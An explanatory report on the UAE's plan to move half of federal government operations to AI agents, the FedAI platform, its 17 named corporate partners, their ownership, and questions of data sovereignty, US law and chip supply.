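# The UAE's 17 AI Partners and Its Plan to Run Half of Government Operations with AI Agents

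## The UAE federal government and what "agentic AI" means

On 27 November 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) named 17 companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, as the first partners in FedAI. FedAI is a shared platform for ministries and other federal bodies to build and run AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over several steps instead of only answering a question. The platform supports the Agentic AI Project, a programme from April 2026 that aims to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years.

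### Two tiers of government

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Each has a hereditary ruler and its own government. The constitution lists the subjects that belong to the federal government, such as defence, foreign affairs, nationality and immigration, and leaves the rest to the emirates. The federal government therefore handles residents' identity cards, work permits and federal taxes, while the emirate issues permits such as a shop licence in Dubai or a parking permit in Abu Dhabi.

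The Agentic AI Project covers the federal government. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the official English text of the April announcement, the rollout proceeds in phases through "ministries and federal entities". Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reported that the Cabinet approved FedAI for the same entities on 25 November. So "half of government" in the headlines means half of the federal government. A shop licence issued by Dubai is not counted, however Dubai processes it.

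News coverage often conflates federal and emirate programmes, and progress in Abu Dhabi or Dubai is easy to mistake for progress on the federal target. A May editorial, The National's *The UAE is on a journey* (2026), cited the TAMM app as evidence of the UAE's record with AI in public services, but TAMM is a service of the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector* describes a separate agentic AI programme for private companies in Dubai, with the same two-year deadline as the federal target.

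One new federal body does have a role in the emirates. In June 2026 the government created the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority by merging the work of three older offices. Its mandate, as described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, is to set standards and ensure that federal entities comply with them. It has a weaker role between the federal and local levels, where its task is "alignment and integration".

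### Who directs, oversees and runs the project

Several of the people involved hold office in both tiers, and their names can look similar to outsiders. "Bin" means "son of". The president and Sheikh Mansour are brothers, and Sheikh Hamdan is the prime minister's son.

| Person | Office | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan | President of the UAE, ruler of Abu Dhabi | Gave the directive |
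| Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum | Vice president and prime minister, ruler of Dubai | Announced the project in April; chairs the Cabinet |
| Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Vice president, deputy prime minister, chairman of the Presidential Court | Oversees the project |
| Mohammad Al Gergawi | Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Chairs the committee that runs it |
| Omar Sultan Al Olama | Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence | Chairs the AI and Data Authority |
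| Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed Al Maktoum | Deputy prime minister and defence minister, crown prince of Dubai | Presided at the partner announcement |

Sheikh Mansour oversees the project through the Ministerial Development Council, a standing body that examines policies and draft laws before they reach the Cabinet. After the April announcement, the prime minister renamed it the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, Mansour chairs the council, which also supervises plans to extend AI across federal work. In September the council reviewed the plan for FedAI. Middle East AI News reported that at the same meeting the council moved the whole project from a first phase, in which ministries surveyed their services and set priorities, into implementation.

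Al Gergawi is more closely involved in the daily work. The April text named him head of a "taskforce", while TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* calls him chairman of the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project. The committee issues the project's rules and its guides for ministries.

Sheikh Hamdan's role is less clear than the headlines suggest. *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (The National, 2026) describes him as overseeing the expansion. In *UAE's next AI leap*, Gokulan (2026) wrote that Sheikh Hamdan announced it in a post on X. Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) reproduced the Arabic text of that post, in which he wrote only that he "witnessed" the government's announcement. He was the senior figure present, but none of these accounts puts him in charge of the platform.

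### Twenty years of digital services

The government presents agentic AI as the next stage of about twenty years of digital work. That work began with e-government, which put forms and payments on websites. In 2013 the prime minister launched "smart government", which moved services to mobile phones. UAE Pass, a digital identity, later let residents prove who they were to many bodies with one login. In 2017 the country appointed Al Olama as minister of state for artificial intelligence, the first such post in the world. A later programme, Government Services 2.0, introduced "proactive" services, which start from data the government already holds.

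Agents need some of this to work, because software cannot renew a document for a person it cannot identify, or fill in a form from records that another ministry does not share. The Cabinet meeting that launched the project in April also approved a data-sharing policy, under which one government body should collect a piece of information once and others should reuse it.

### One renewal, handled three ways

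Suppose a factory has to renew a licence from a federal ministry and has moved since the last renewal. The government plans to offer similar transactions through Mira, its upcoming public assistant. 24.ae's *الإمارات تعتمد أول استراتيجية حكومية على مستوى العالم للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026) lists renewals of work contracts and of the industrial register among the first services.

With fixed-rule automation, the owner fills in an online form. A program checks that the fee has arrived, that the required documents are there and that the address matches the ministry's record. The address does not match, so the program rejects the application. Programmers wrote these checks in advance, and the program applies them to every application in the same way. It cannot handle a situation that nobody foresaw.

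If the owner asks a chatbot why the application was rejected, it explains that a change of address needs a new lease document and a separate amendment form, and perhaps links to the form. The owner still has to find the lease, complete the form and apply again. If the chatbot is wrong, the owner has bad advice, but the ministry's records are unchanged.

An agent starts from the goal and works out the steps itself, without a sequence written in advance for that case. The owner writes that the licence needs renewing and that the factory has moved. The agent looks up the licence, finds that it shows the old address, and works out that the amendment has to come before the renewal. It then retrieves the new lease if it has access, completes both forms, requests payment and later checks that the renewal went through.

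The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) defines agentic AI as AI that can "decide the steps needed and use available tools to achieve a specific goal". The freedom to choose steps lets an agent handle the factory's move. It also creates a new kind of error, since an agent can choose a wrong step, such as amending the record of a similarly named company, and then continue from there.

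Some services labelled agentic AI do not need an agent. Amr Kamel, the chief executive of Microsoft UAE, gave The National (2026) an example of agentic AI in which a permit application identifies missing documents before the applicant submits it. A fixed checklist can often do that. Anyone measuring how much of the government has "moved to agentic AI" will have to decide whether to count improved application forms.

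### Suggesting, acting after approval, acting alone

Agents also differ in how much they may do on their own. At the lowest level of autonomy, the system only makes suggestions. In the factory's case, it would read the file and recommend renewal, and an official would make the decision and enter it. Since January 2026, the UAE Cabinet has had an advisory member of this kind, the "National Artificial Intelligence System", which can mislead ministers but cannot enact anything. Dubai Media Office described its role as supporting decisions and analysing them in real time.

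A system with more autonomy prepares the amendment, the renewal and the letter to the owner, then acts once an official approves them. How much protection this gives depends on the official's workload. An official can read ten files a day, but with a thousand will mostly be confirming what the system proposes.

At the highest degree, the system renews or refuses the licence on its own, and the decision takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Staff may still review decisions afterwards, for instance by checking a sample each week or reopening a case when the owner complains, but by then the factory may already have been without its licence for some days.

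A single service can combine all of these. A ministry could let an agent grant routine renewals on its own, require human approval for changes of address, and allow the agent only to recommend refusals. This is probably sensible because a mistaken renewal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken refusal. But when a service combines them, the public can learn very little from the label "agentic" about who made a given decision.

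Descriptions of the UAE's plans differ on how much control humans will keep. In April the prime minister spoke of AI that can run a series of actions "without human intervention". The National's May editorial described agents working with "minimal supervision", and *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) referred to "limited human intervention". The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) emphasised "human control over consequential decisions", which leaves open which decisions count as consequential. According to Middle East AI News, the project's strategic track, which brings AI into policymaking, follows the principle "human leads, AI enables". The government's page for the public refers to "permitted" and "authorised" actions, which could mean that an official approves every case or that a ministry authorises many cases in advance.

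### "Autonomous" in English, "assisting" in Arabic

Official descriptions in English tend towards the top of the scale. The prime minister's April statement says agentic AI is for "autonomous execution and decision-making". A later progress report, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, describes models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". Emirates247's *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, used "self-executing AI".

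The official Arabic name, by contrast, is الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد (*al-dhaka' al-istina'i al-musa'id*), literally "assisting artificial intelligence". Aletihad's *"الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تُطلق "نظام عمل مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد"* (2026) reports that the national committee, whose own name includes the term, issued working rules for the project in August, so the term was in official use by then at the latest. Al Bayan's account of the partner announcement prints "Agentic AI" in Latin letters directly after the Arabic phrase, so the two are meant as equivalents. Yet *musa'id* is also the ordinary word for an assistant, and 24.ae uses it for Mira, the "personal government assistant". Arabic has a closer word for an agent, *wakil*, which in law means someone with the power to act on another person's behalf.

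This may just be a translator's choice, since "agentic" is awkward in most languages and "assisting" sounds friendlier. The English has also softened in places, with the November Cabinet text referring to "models supported by Agentic AI". Neither the Arabic nor the English wording establishes whether human approval will be required.

Still, the two words describe different ways of running a government. If AI assists, an official refused the factory's renewal, and the owner can ask that official for reasons. If AI executes and decides, there may be no such official until the owner complains. The choice of word also affects what a ministry must do to meet the 50% target. A department whose staff decide every case with the help of AI drafts could fairly report that it had made the change under the Arabic name, but under the April English wording it would have to hand at least some of the decisions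 to AI.

### Where the information comes from

Almost all public information about the project comes from the government. The state news agency, WAM, and the Dubai government's media office issue the main texts. An Abu Dhabi government media company owns the newspaper Aletihad, and a Dubai government media company owns Al Bayan and Emirates247. The National belongs to International Media Investments, which is controlled by Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the project. Gulf News is privately owned, but its report of the November Cabinet meeting is a WAM text. A 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offence to spread false news or reports that contradict official announcements online, which discourages local journalists from testing the government's claims.

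These sources are good evidence of what the Cabinet approved and who holds which post, but poor evidence of whether an agent works. Coverage from further afield is of limited help because some of it also relies on the government. Computer Weekly, a British trade publication, built its account of the April announcement around the prime minister's words, and Middle East AI News gives "UAE Government" as the source of its September report. Some of the experts in the local press also have a stake in the plan. Kamel's employer, Microsoft, is one of the 17 partners.

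## The 17 partners and what they have joined

The government presented the partners on Friday 27 November 2026, two days after the Cabinet approved FedAI. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister, and Sheikh Hamdan, the crown prince of Dubai, appeared with officials and technology executives. Arabic.AI, a UAE company that develops Arabic language models, sent its chief technology officer, according to the press release *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (Wamda, 2026).

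TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan witnesses 17 partners joining UAE Agentic AI ecosystem* reproduces Sheikh Hamdan's English post about the event, in which he again wrote that he "witnessed" the announcement. Sheikh Mansour still oversees the project.

The English and Arabic versions of the post differ on what the partners are for. In the English version, which Gokulan quoted, the goal is to "integrate AI into everyday government operations". In the Arabic version, which Al Bayan printed, the goal is to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work. This implies that much of the government's AI was still on trial seven months into a two-year programme. Al Olama said that technologies keep changing and that governments which invest in readiness and continuous learning stay ahead.

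### The list

Al Bayan printed all 17 names in Arabic on the day of the announcement, but English-language coverage gave only part of the list. TAG 91.1 and Arabic.AI's press release both named Etisalat (or its parent, e&), Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, and neither mentioned any company from the G42 group. Two days later, CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) wrongly reported that the full list was still unpublished.

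Al Bayan does not say what each company will supply, so the last column of this table is inferred from what each one normally sells.

| Partner | Owner | Home country | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Private; investors include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft | UAE | Parent of the next three companies |
| Inception42 | G42 | UAE | AI agents and software to run them |
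| Presight | G42 (majority); shares trade in Abu Dhabi | UAE | Data analysis, applications |
| Core42 | G42 | UAE | Cloud, access to AI models |
| Etisalat (e&) | Emirates Investment Authority (60%) | UAE | Telecoms, data centres |
| du | Emirates Investment Authority (just over half) | UAE | Telecoms, cloud |
| Moro Hub | Digital DEWA, part of Dubai's state-controlled utility | UAE | Data centres, cloud |
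| Microsoft | Public shareholders | US | Cloud, models, office software |
| AWS | Amazon | US | Cloud, models |
| Google Cloud | Alphabet | US | Cloud, models |
| Oracle | Public shareholders | US | Cloud, databases |
| IBM | Public shareholders | US | Cloud, business software |
| Cohere | Private investors | Canada | Language models |
| SAAL | Private; owner unconfirmed | UAE | Data and AI applications |
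| Open Innovation | Private; owner unconfirmed | UAE | Software for managing AI computing |
| Arabic.AI | Private; led by its founder, Nour Al Hassan | UAE | Arabic language models |
| EDC | Probably 7X, under the Emirates Investment Authority | UAE | Document checks, applications |

A separate group of nine companies joined a staff training programme on the same day (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*).

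### Identifying Inception42 and EDC

Inception42 is the new name of G42's Inception. Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42* describes the rebrand, which began in June 2026, as a shift "from a research institute to a sovereign agentic AI deployer". G42's *Inception* page confirms the link by showing the Inception42 logo under the old name.

G42 created Core42 in 2023 by merging Inception with two other businesses, G42 Cloud and Injazat. Inception later became a separate G42 company again, and both it and Core42 are now among the 17 partners.

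EDC is harder to identify because Al Bayan prints only the initials. The best candidate is the Electronic Documents Centre, which EDC's *Who We Are* describes as a "semi government company" under Emirates Post Group. That group now trades as 7X and belongs to the Emirates Investment Authority, according to Construction Business News Middle East. The centre's business also fits, since EDC's *AI Services and Automation* advertises agents that run on computers inside the UAE and check identity cards, visas and trade licences, with staff able to take over a case at any point. In the example of the factory that has moved, software like this could compare the address on the new lease with the one on the licence.

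However, that page does not mention FedAI, and at least one other Emirati company uses the same initials. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) used "EDC" for Emirates Driving Company when it added driving lessons to the TAMM app. The documents company is much more likely to be the partner, because a driving school is unlikely to supply AI agents, but no official text gives the full name.

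### Who owns the partners

Four of the 17 partners are G42 and its subsidiaries, so the list covers 14 separate corporate groups. Six partners are foreign, of which five are American and one is Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. No Chinese or European company is on the list. Cohere already sells to the public sector elsewhere. *OpenText, Cohere to bring AI to governments, regulated industries* (TechNX, 2026) describes Cohere's plan to do so with OpenText, another Canadian company.

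The other 11 are Emirati, and the state controls at least three of them. The Emirates Investment Authority, the federal government's sovereign wealth fund, has majority stakes in e& and du. Moro Hub belongs to Digital DEWA, which, according to Dubai Media Office, is wholly owned by Dubai's electricity and water utility. If EDC is the documents company, the state controls it too.

Counting G42 as state-linked is a judgement call. It is a private company, but Mubadala owns part of it, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president and Sheikh Mansour. If G42's four companies are included, eight of the 17 partners are state-linked. The other Emirati partners, SAAL, Open Innovation and Arabic.AI, have no known state owner.

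The federal government is therefore a controlling shareholder in some of its own suppliers. Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the project, has chaired the Emirates Investment Authority for most of its existence. Such overlaps are common in the Gulf, where state companies dominate telecoms and energy, and e& would be an obvious supplier under any procurement rules. But the overlaps make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a ministry chose a state company for its price and quality or for some other reason.

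Several partners also had government work before FedAI existed. At the GITEX technology fair in 2025, the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement announced agreements with Core42 for sovereign cloud, with Etisalat for a network connecting all the emirate's government bodies, and with Microsoft for AI governance and cloud services. OGN reported that Presight and the state nuclear company built an AI platform for the nuclear company's staff. Such companies know how the government buys and where it stores its data, which probably gives them an advantage over Cohere or Oracle.

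Some of the partners build on each other's products. *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations* (Zaman, 2026) describes one such combination. A ministry would build an agent in Catalyst, Inception42's software for creating and running agents. The agent would reach its AI model through Compass, a service from Core42, and an official would use the agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. One agent could therefore bring revenue to three partners, two of which, Inception42 and Core42, belong to the same group.

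### G42 and the disputes about it

G42 started in Abu Dhabi in 2018 and now provides most of what an AI system needs. A Mercedes-AMG F1 sponsorship page describes Core42 as the group's cloud and high-performance computing business and Inception as its "AI models factory". It also lists Khazna, a data centre company. Khazna is not a FedAI partner, although the other companies may well rent space from it.

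The first major controversy concerned ToTok, a free messaging and calling app that spread quickly in the UAE in 2019, partly because the country blocked internet calls on WhatsApp and Skype. In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, that the Emirati government was using ToTok to follow its users' conversations and movements. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The Associated Press then found company records that named G42 as the sole registered shareholder of the firm behind ToTok. ToTok denied spying on anyone, and one of its creators told the AP that he knew of no link to the intelligence services.

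A second dispute was about G42's ties to China. The company had used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials worried that advanced US technology could reach China through G42. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the US House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, alleging links to companies that support the Chinese military. G42 rejected the allegations.

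By then G42 had begun to move away from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Early in 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which lists the deal under 16 April. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

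Relations with Washington have since become much warmer. PR Newswire's *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (2026) is a G42 release about a joint appearance in Davos by Peng and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser. It refers to US approvals for chip exports and to a planned five-gigawatt UAE–US AI campus. The release is G42's own publicity, but the US government itself approved the chip exports, which suggests that it now considers the China risk manageable.

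They have little bearing on the ToTok allegation, which concerned surveillance by the Emirati state and was based on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. That dispute is also more relevant to residents, because agents in federal ministries would work with tax, residence and employment records. The government already holds those records, so the main question is which bodies and suppliers could see or combine them once agents are in use.

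### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but ministries might still be able to use their models through cloud companies that resell them. Microsoft's Azure offers OpenAI's models, and Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud offer Anthropic's Claude. A ministry that bought Microsoft 365 Copilot would be using OpenAI's technology without any agreement with OpenAI.

FedAI's rules may still exclude a model that is sold through Azure or AWS. Al Bayan's text promises sovereign hosting for "open models", which probably means open-weight models that the government can download and run on its own computers. OpenAI has released a few of these, but its main GPT models are closed, as are all of Anthropic's. A closed model runs only where its developer or an authorised cloud company hosts it. The government has not said whether ministries may send federal records to closed models, or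 whether the host would need to run them inside the UAE.

The omission is probably because the list favours companies that can host and support systems for a government, and a ministry can buy the models through them. Poor relations are an unlikely reason. OpenAI is a planned user of the UAE–US campus, and Gulf News has reported on a separate project between the company and the emirate of Abu Dhabi. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs and G42 helped to found, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

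### What "partner" means

Governments use the word "partner" for several different arrangements. The loosest is with an approved supplier, a company that officials have checked and that ministries may buy from but do not have to. Under a framework agreement, the government and the supplier also settle prices and terms in advance, so a ministry can place an order without a new tender. A contract commits the government to buying something specific. Some partners are investors, who put their own money into a project and expect a return.

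The evidence suggests that FedAI's 17 partners are approved suppliers. Al Bayan describes an "AI gateway" where federal entities can browse "approved suppliers", their products, examples of use and the technical requirements for connecting them, then pick what suits their needs. The text also calls the 17 a first group, so the government presumably expects to add more.

FedAI may also involve a framework agreement, although the same text doesn't mention prices or an agreement on terms. According to the text, FedAI will make government procurement more efficient and lower the cost of developing and using AI. Negotiating prices once for the whole federal government would do both, but shared software and fewer duplicate projects could also cut costs.

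No contract values or terms are public. Arabic.AI said in a statement that it will "contribute its sovereign AI capabilities" to FedAI, and its founder called it a "privilege" to be named a partner. The statement does not mention a ministry, a product to be delivered, a sum or a date. A company that had won a federal contract would normally want to say so, although the government may have asked it not to. Several other partners, including e&, du and Presight, are publicly listed and must disclose information that could move their share price, so a very large order would probably become public.

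Abu Dhabi's emirate government has been more specific about its suppliers. The UAE Government's page *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP* describes the emirate's agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a sovereign cloud that can process more than 11 million digital interactions a day. Nothing published about FedAI gives comparable detail about the customer, the suppliers and what they are to build.

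Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (2026) connected Inception42's government work with a collaboration between G42 and Microsoft that would bring $15.2 billion of AI investment to the UAE. Microsoft gave the same figure in November 2025 for its total spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, which includes data centres, running costs and its stake in G42. The figure is not the value of a FedAI contract, and there is no sign that the 17 companies are paying to take part in FedAI.

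Circuit's article also shows that at least one partner was working with the federal government months before the list came out. In July it reported that Inception42 planned to start deploying agents across federal bodies that quarter. The company's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, said the rollout had a fixed timetable and agencies were beginning to use the systems. If so, Inception42 presumably already had some agreement with them, and partner status in November gave it access to a wider group of customers. Circuit's headline says the company "installs" agents, but the article's first sentence describes only a plan to do so.

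For most of the others, the value of being a partner will depend on orders that ministries have not yet placed. They should have plenty to bid for, since the projects ministries submitted in the first phase are now due for launch, according to Middle East AI News. But the partners' offerings overlap heavily. A ministry that needs cloud computing could probably go to any of eight partners, and some of the 17 may never receive an order.

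## FedAI: a shared platform under government control

Ministries are meant to order from the 17 partners through FedAI. The government has not published a user guide, but official accounts from August and November give enough detail to reconstruct how the platform should work. For example, the ministry that licenses factories might want an agent that can renew the licence of a factory that has moved.

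### From the gateway to a running agent

The ministry's staff would start at the National AI Gateway, which the Cabinet text in Gulf News calls a "single secure point of access". They could browse approved suppliers, their products and a collection of use cases there. If the labour ministry already has an agent that compares documents with a company's records, the factory ministry could adapt it instead of commissioning a new one.

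The staff would then choose a model. Al Bayan's August report on a workshop for ministries gives the most technical public account of this step. FedAI's "inference layer", where trained models run and produce answers, offers commercial models as well as open-weight models with sovereign hosting, and the government can add others later. Ministries should therefore be able to use closed models such as GPT or Claude if a partner supplies them.

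Next the agent has to connect to the ministry's systems so it can read the licence register, confirm the owner's identity through UAE Pass, request payment and enter the new address. The gateway is supposed to list the requirements for such connections, but they are not public. These requirements probably matter more for safety than the choice of model, because they determine whether an agent can only read the register or also change it.

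Once connected, the agent would run in FedAI's shared environment, so the ministry would not need its own AI servers. It is unclear who would monitor the agent. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers audit continuously, but this is unconfirmed because neither the Cabinet text nor Al Bayan's reports mention it.

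If the agent works, the ministry could share it through FedAI, and another licensing body could connect a copy to a different register. That would save months of work but also spread mistakes. If the agent misreads one type of lease, every copy will too, and someone will have to know which ministries use which version to fix them all.

The official descriptions leave it unclear what the gateway does. Al Bayan's November account describes something close to a catalogue, which staff visit when planning a project. The August report describes an access point for managing and running applications. In the software industry, an "AI gateway" usually means a program that handles every request between agents and models. It checks which agent sent the request, passes it to the right model, and records the cost and the answer.

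If FedAI's gateway works like that, officials could see what all the agents are doing and cut off a faulty model within minutes. But if the gateway failed, every agent would stop, whereas a catalogue could go offline for a day with little disruption.

### Why the government wants one platform

The government expects FedAI to lower costs, speed up purchasing and let ministries reuse each other's work. These expectations are reasonable because, without a shared platform, dozens of federal entities would each have to check suppliers, negotiate terms and hire engineers, and the smaller ones would struggle to do this well. The savings depend on how similar the ministries' needs are. Document checks are much the same in every ministry, but an agent for tax audits has few uses outside the tax authority.

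Faster purchasing also needs new rules, and the Cabinet approved a section on AI procurement for the federal government's financial policies on the same day it approved FedAI. The section's contents are not public, but it might settle questions that ordinary software contracts handle badly, such as who pays when a supplier replaces a model and the agent's behaviour changes.

Another reason, which Al Bayan gave in November, is that FedAI offers a governed alternative to the unregulated use of online tools. An official who pastes a long file into a free chatbot for a summary puts that file on a company's servers, perhaps abroad. Banning this rarely works when the tool saves people an hour a day. Providing an approved tool is more likely to work, but some staff will keep using free chatbots if FedAI's models are noticeably weaker or access is slow to get.

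### From August to the Cabinet's approval

FedAI had its name and basic design by 17 August 2026, when Al Bayan reported on the workshop. More than ten suppliers and technology companies featured there, over three months before the government named its 17 partners. Al Olama, who chairs the project's technology and data track, was responsible for the work. Ministries also learned how to assess for themselves whether a system is agentic.

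On 9 September Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council reviewed the plan. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) lists FedAI beside two smaller initiatives, competitions for government employees and a customer experience lab for trying out agents in public services. At that point the council was still discussing setting up FedAI.

The Cabinet approved FedAI's launch on 25 November. In a post that Al Bayan printed the same day, the prime minister called it a "unified, secure and sovereign" infrastructure for developing and running agents. The partner announcement followed two days later, and by then officials were describing the platform as launched. None of these announcements names a ministry that is running an agent on it.

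Several basic facts are also missing:

- which organisation operates FedAI day to day, and in which data centres
- which models are available, and what a ministry pays for them
- which kinds of records a ministry may send to a commercial model
- who can read the logs of what agents do
- how much downtime is acceptable, and where the backups are

The programme was also centralising other systems. In early September the Cabinet approved moving the federal government's finance and human resources systems to the cloud, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Agents that handle invoices or staff leave would need to connect to those systems, so FedAI's reliability will depend partly on theirs.

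### What "sovereign" can mean

Governments and cloud companies use "sovereign" loosely. For FedAI it could refer to any of five things: where the data sits, who owns the hardware, whose law binds the supplier, who holds the model's weights, and whether the service would survive if the supplier withdrew. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model.)

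A system can be sovereign in one of these respects and dependent in the others. The two main ways of running a model on FedAI differ in nearly all of them.

| Question | Open-weight model on government servers | Closed model in a US company's UAE data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the data? | In the UAE | In the UAE, if the contract requires it |
| Who owns the hardware? | The government, or a company it hires | The US company |
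| Whose law binds the supplier? | UAE law, though US export rules cover the chips | UAE and US law |
| Who holds the weights? | The government has its own copy | The developer and its authorised hosts |
| Would it survive a withdrawal? | Yes, without updates or support | No |

Published descriptions do not make clear whether the government will own the infrastructure or rent it. The Cabinet text refers to "secure government infrastructure", Arabic.AI's statement on Wamda to "government infrastructure", and CairoScene to "government-controlled infrastructure". All three phrases would fit a building that the government owns, but they might also fit a section of Core42's or Microsoft's cloud rented under special contract terms.

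#### An open-weight model on government servers

Once engineers have installed an open-weight model inside the government's network, an agent can process a factory's lease without sending it outside that network. The model's developer cannot see the requests, raise the price or withdraw the model, and the agent would keep working even if the developer went bankrupt.

The government would have to install the model, fix security holes in the software around it, and test each replacement, or pay a partner to do so. A commercial supplier usually handles this work. Even when the supplier is Emirati, much of the underlying software can be American. Core42's sovereign cloud, for example, runs on Microsoft's Azure technology.

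#### A closed model in a US company's data centre

A closed model is easier to use. The ministry sends it text and gets an answer, and the cloud company handles everything else. The ministry can also use the strongest models available, which matters when an agent has to work through twenty steps without losing track.

A ministry's data can leave the UAE even when a cloud company has a data centre there. Cloud companies often offer new models first through "global" services, which may process a request in whichever country has spare capacity. To keep its data in the UAE, a ministry has to choose a local service, and it may have to wait for one. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it would process Copilot requests inside the UAE for qualifying organisations from early 2026.

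Encryption only partly protects a ministry's data from the cloud company. The ministry can encrypt its stored files and keep the key, so that the company holds only scrambled text. But the model cannot read scrambled text, so the factory's lease has to be readable somewhere inside the company's machines while the model works on it. Special chips can shield the data during processing, but the ministry then has to trust the chipmaker and the company's account of how it set them up.

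Cohere and Google offer a middle option. Cohere licenses models that customers install on their own servers, and Google can supply its Gemini models on hardware in the customer's building, disconnected from the internet. Both arrangements keep the data with the customer without revealing the model's weights. This may be the most attractive option for a government that wants strong models and tight control of its records. The government would still depend on the supplier for updates, and usually for permission to keep using the model when the licence expires.

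### American law and American chips

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities with a valid warrant or court order to demand data that a US provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad, including in Dubai or Abu Dhabi. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's head of legal affairs whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

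Such a demand for UAE government records is probably unlikely. The two governments are close, and American investigators who want a ministry's file would normally ask for it through official channels, since going behind an ally's back would damage relations. But Washington has sanctioned many UAE-based companies over trade with Iran and Russia, so company registers and customs records are the kind of records its investigators want. A court can also forbid the provider to tell its customer about a demand. It would be sensible to sort records by sensitivity and keep the most sensitive ones away from any supplier that US law can reach. There is no public information on whether FedAI does this.

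An open-weight model on government servers largely avoids the problem because no American company holds the data, but American export controls still apply to the chips.

Nearly all advanced AI runs on chips designed by US companies, mainly Nvidia, and selling the most powerful ones to the UAE requires a US licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Microsoft also needs licences for the chips in its UAE data centres.

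If Washington stopped issuing licences for new chips, FedAI would keep running on those already in the country, which the US government has no known way of switching off. But the UAE government wants agents in half of its operations within two years, and agents use far more computing power than chatbots because a single task can involve dozens of requests to the model. Without new chips, ministries would eventually have to ration computing power or use smaller models. The shortage would affect open and closed models alike.

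A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, while exempting models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect. A future administration could bring it back, and then a closed model in the UAE would depend on American decisions about both the chips and the model.

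A supplier can also withdraw with little warning. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Staff lost access to email and company data. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara went to court. The UAE government is a far more important customer, and Microsoft has billions of dollars invested in the country, so a similar cut-off seems very unlikely at present. But a ministry whose agents rely on a single closed model would have few options if it happened. FedAI offers a choice of suppliers, which helps as long as ministries test their agents on a second model before they need it.

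### What happened to Amazon's data centres

The most serious recent failure came in the first days of the Iran war, when Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), now one of FedAI's partners.

After an incident at a UAE site on 1 March 2026, AWS initially referred to "objects" that had caused sparks and fire. Within two days, it confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The AWS statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* describes damage to the buildings and power supply, and water damage from putting out the fires.

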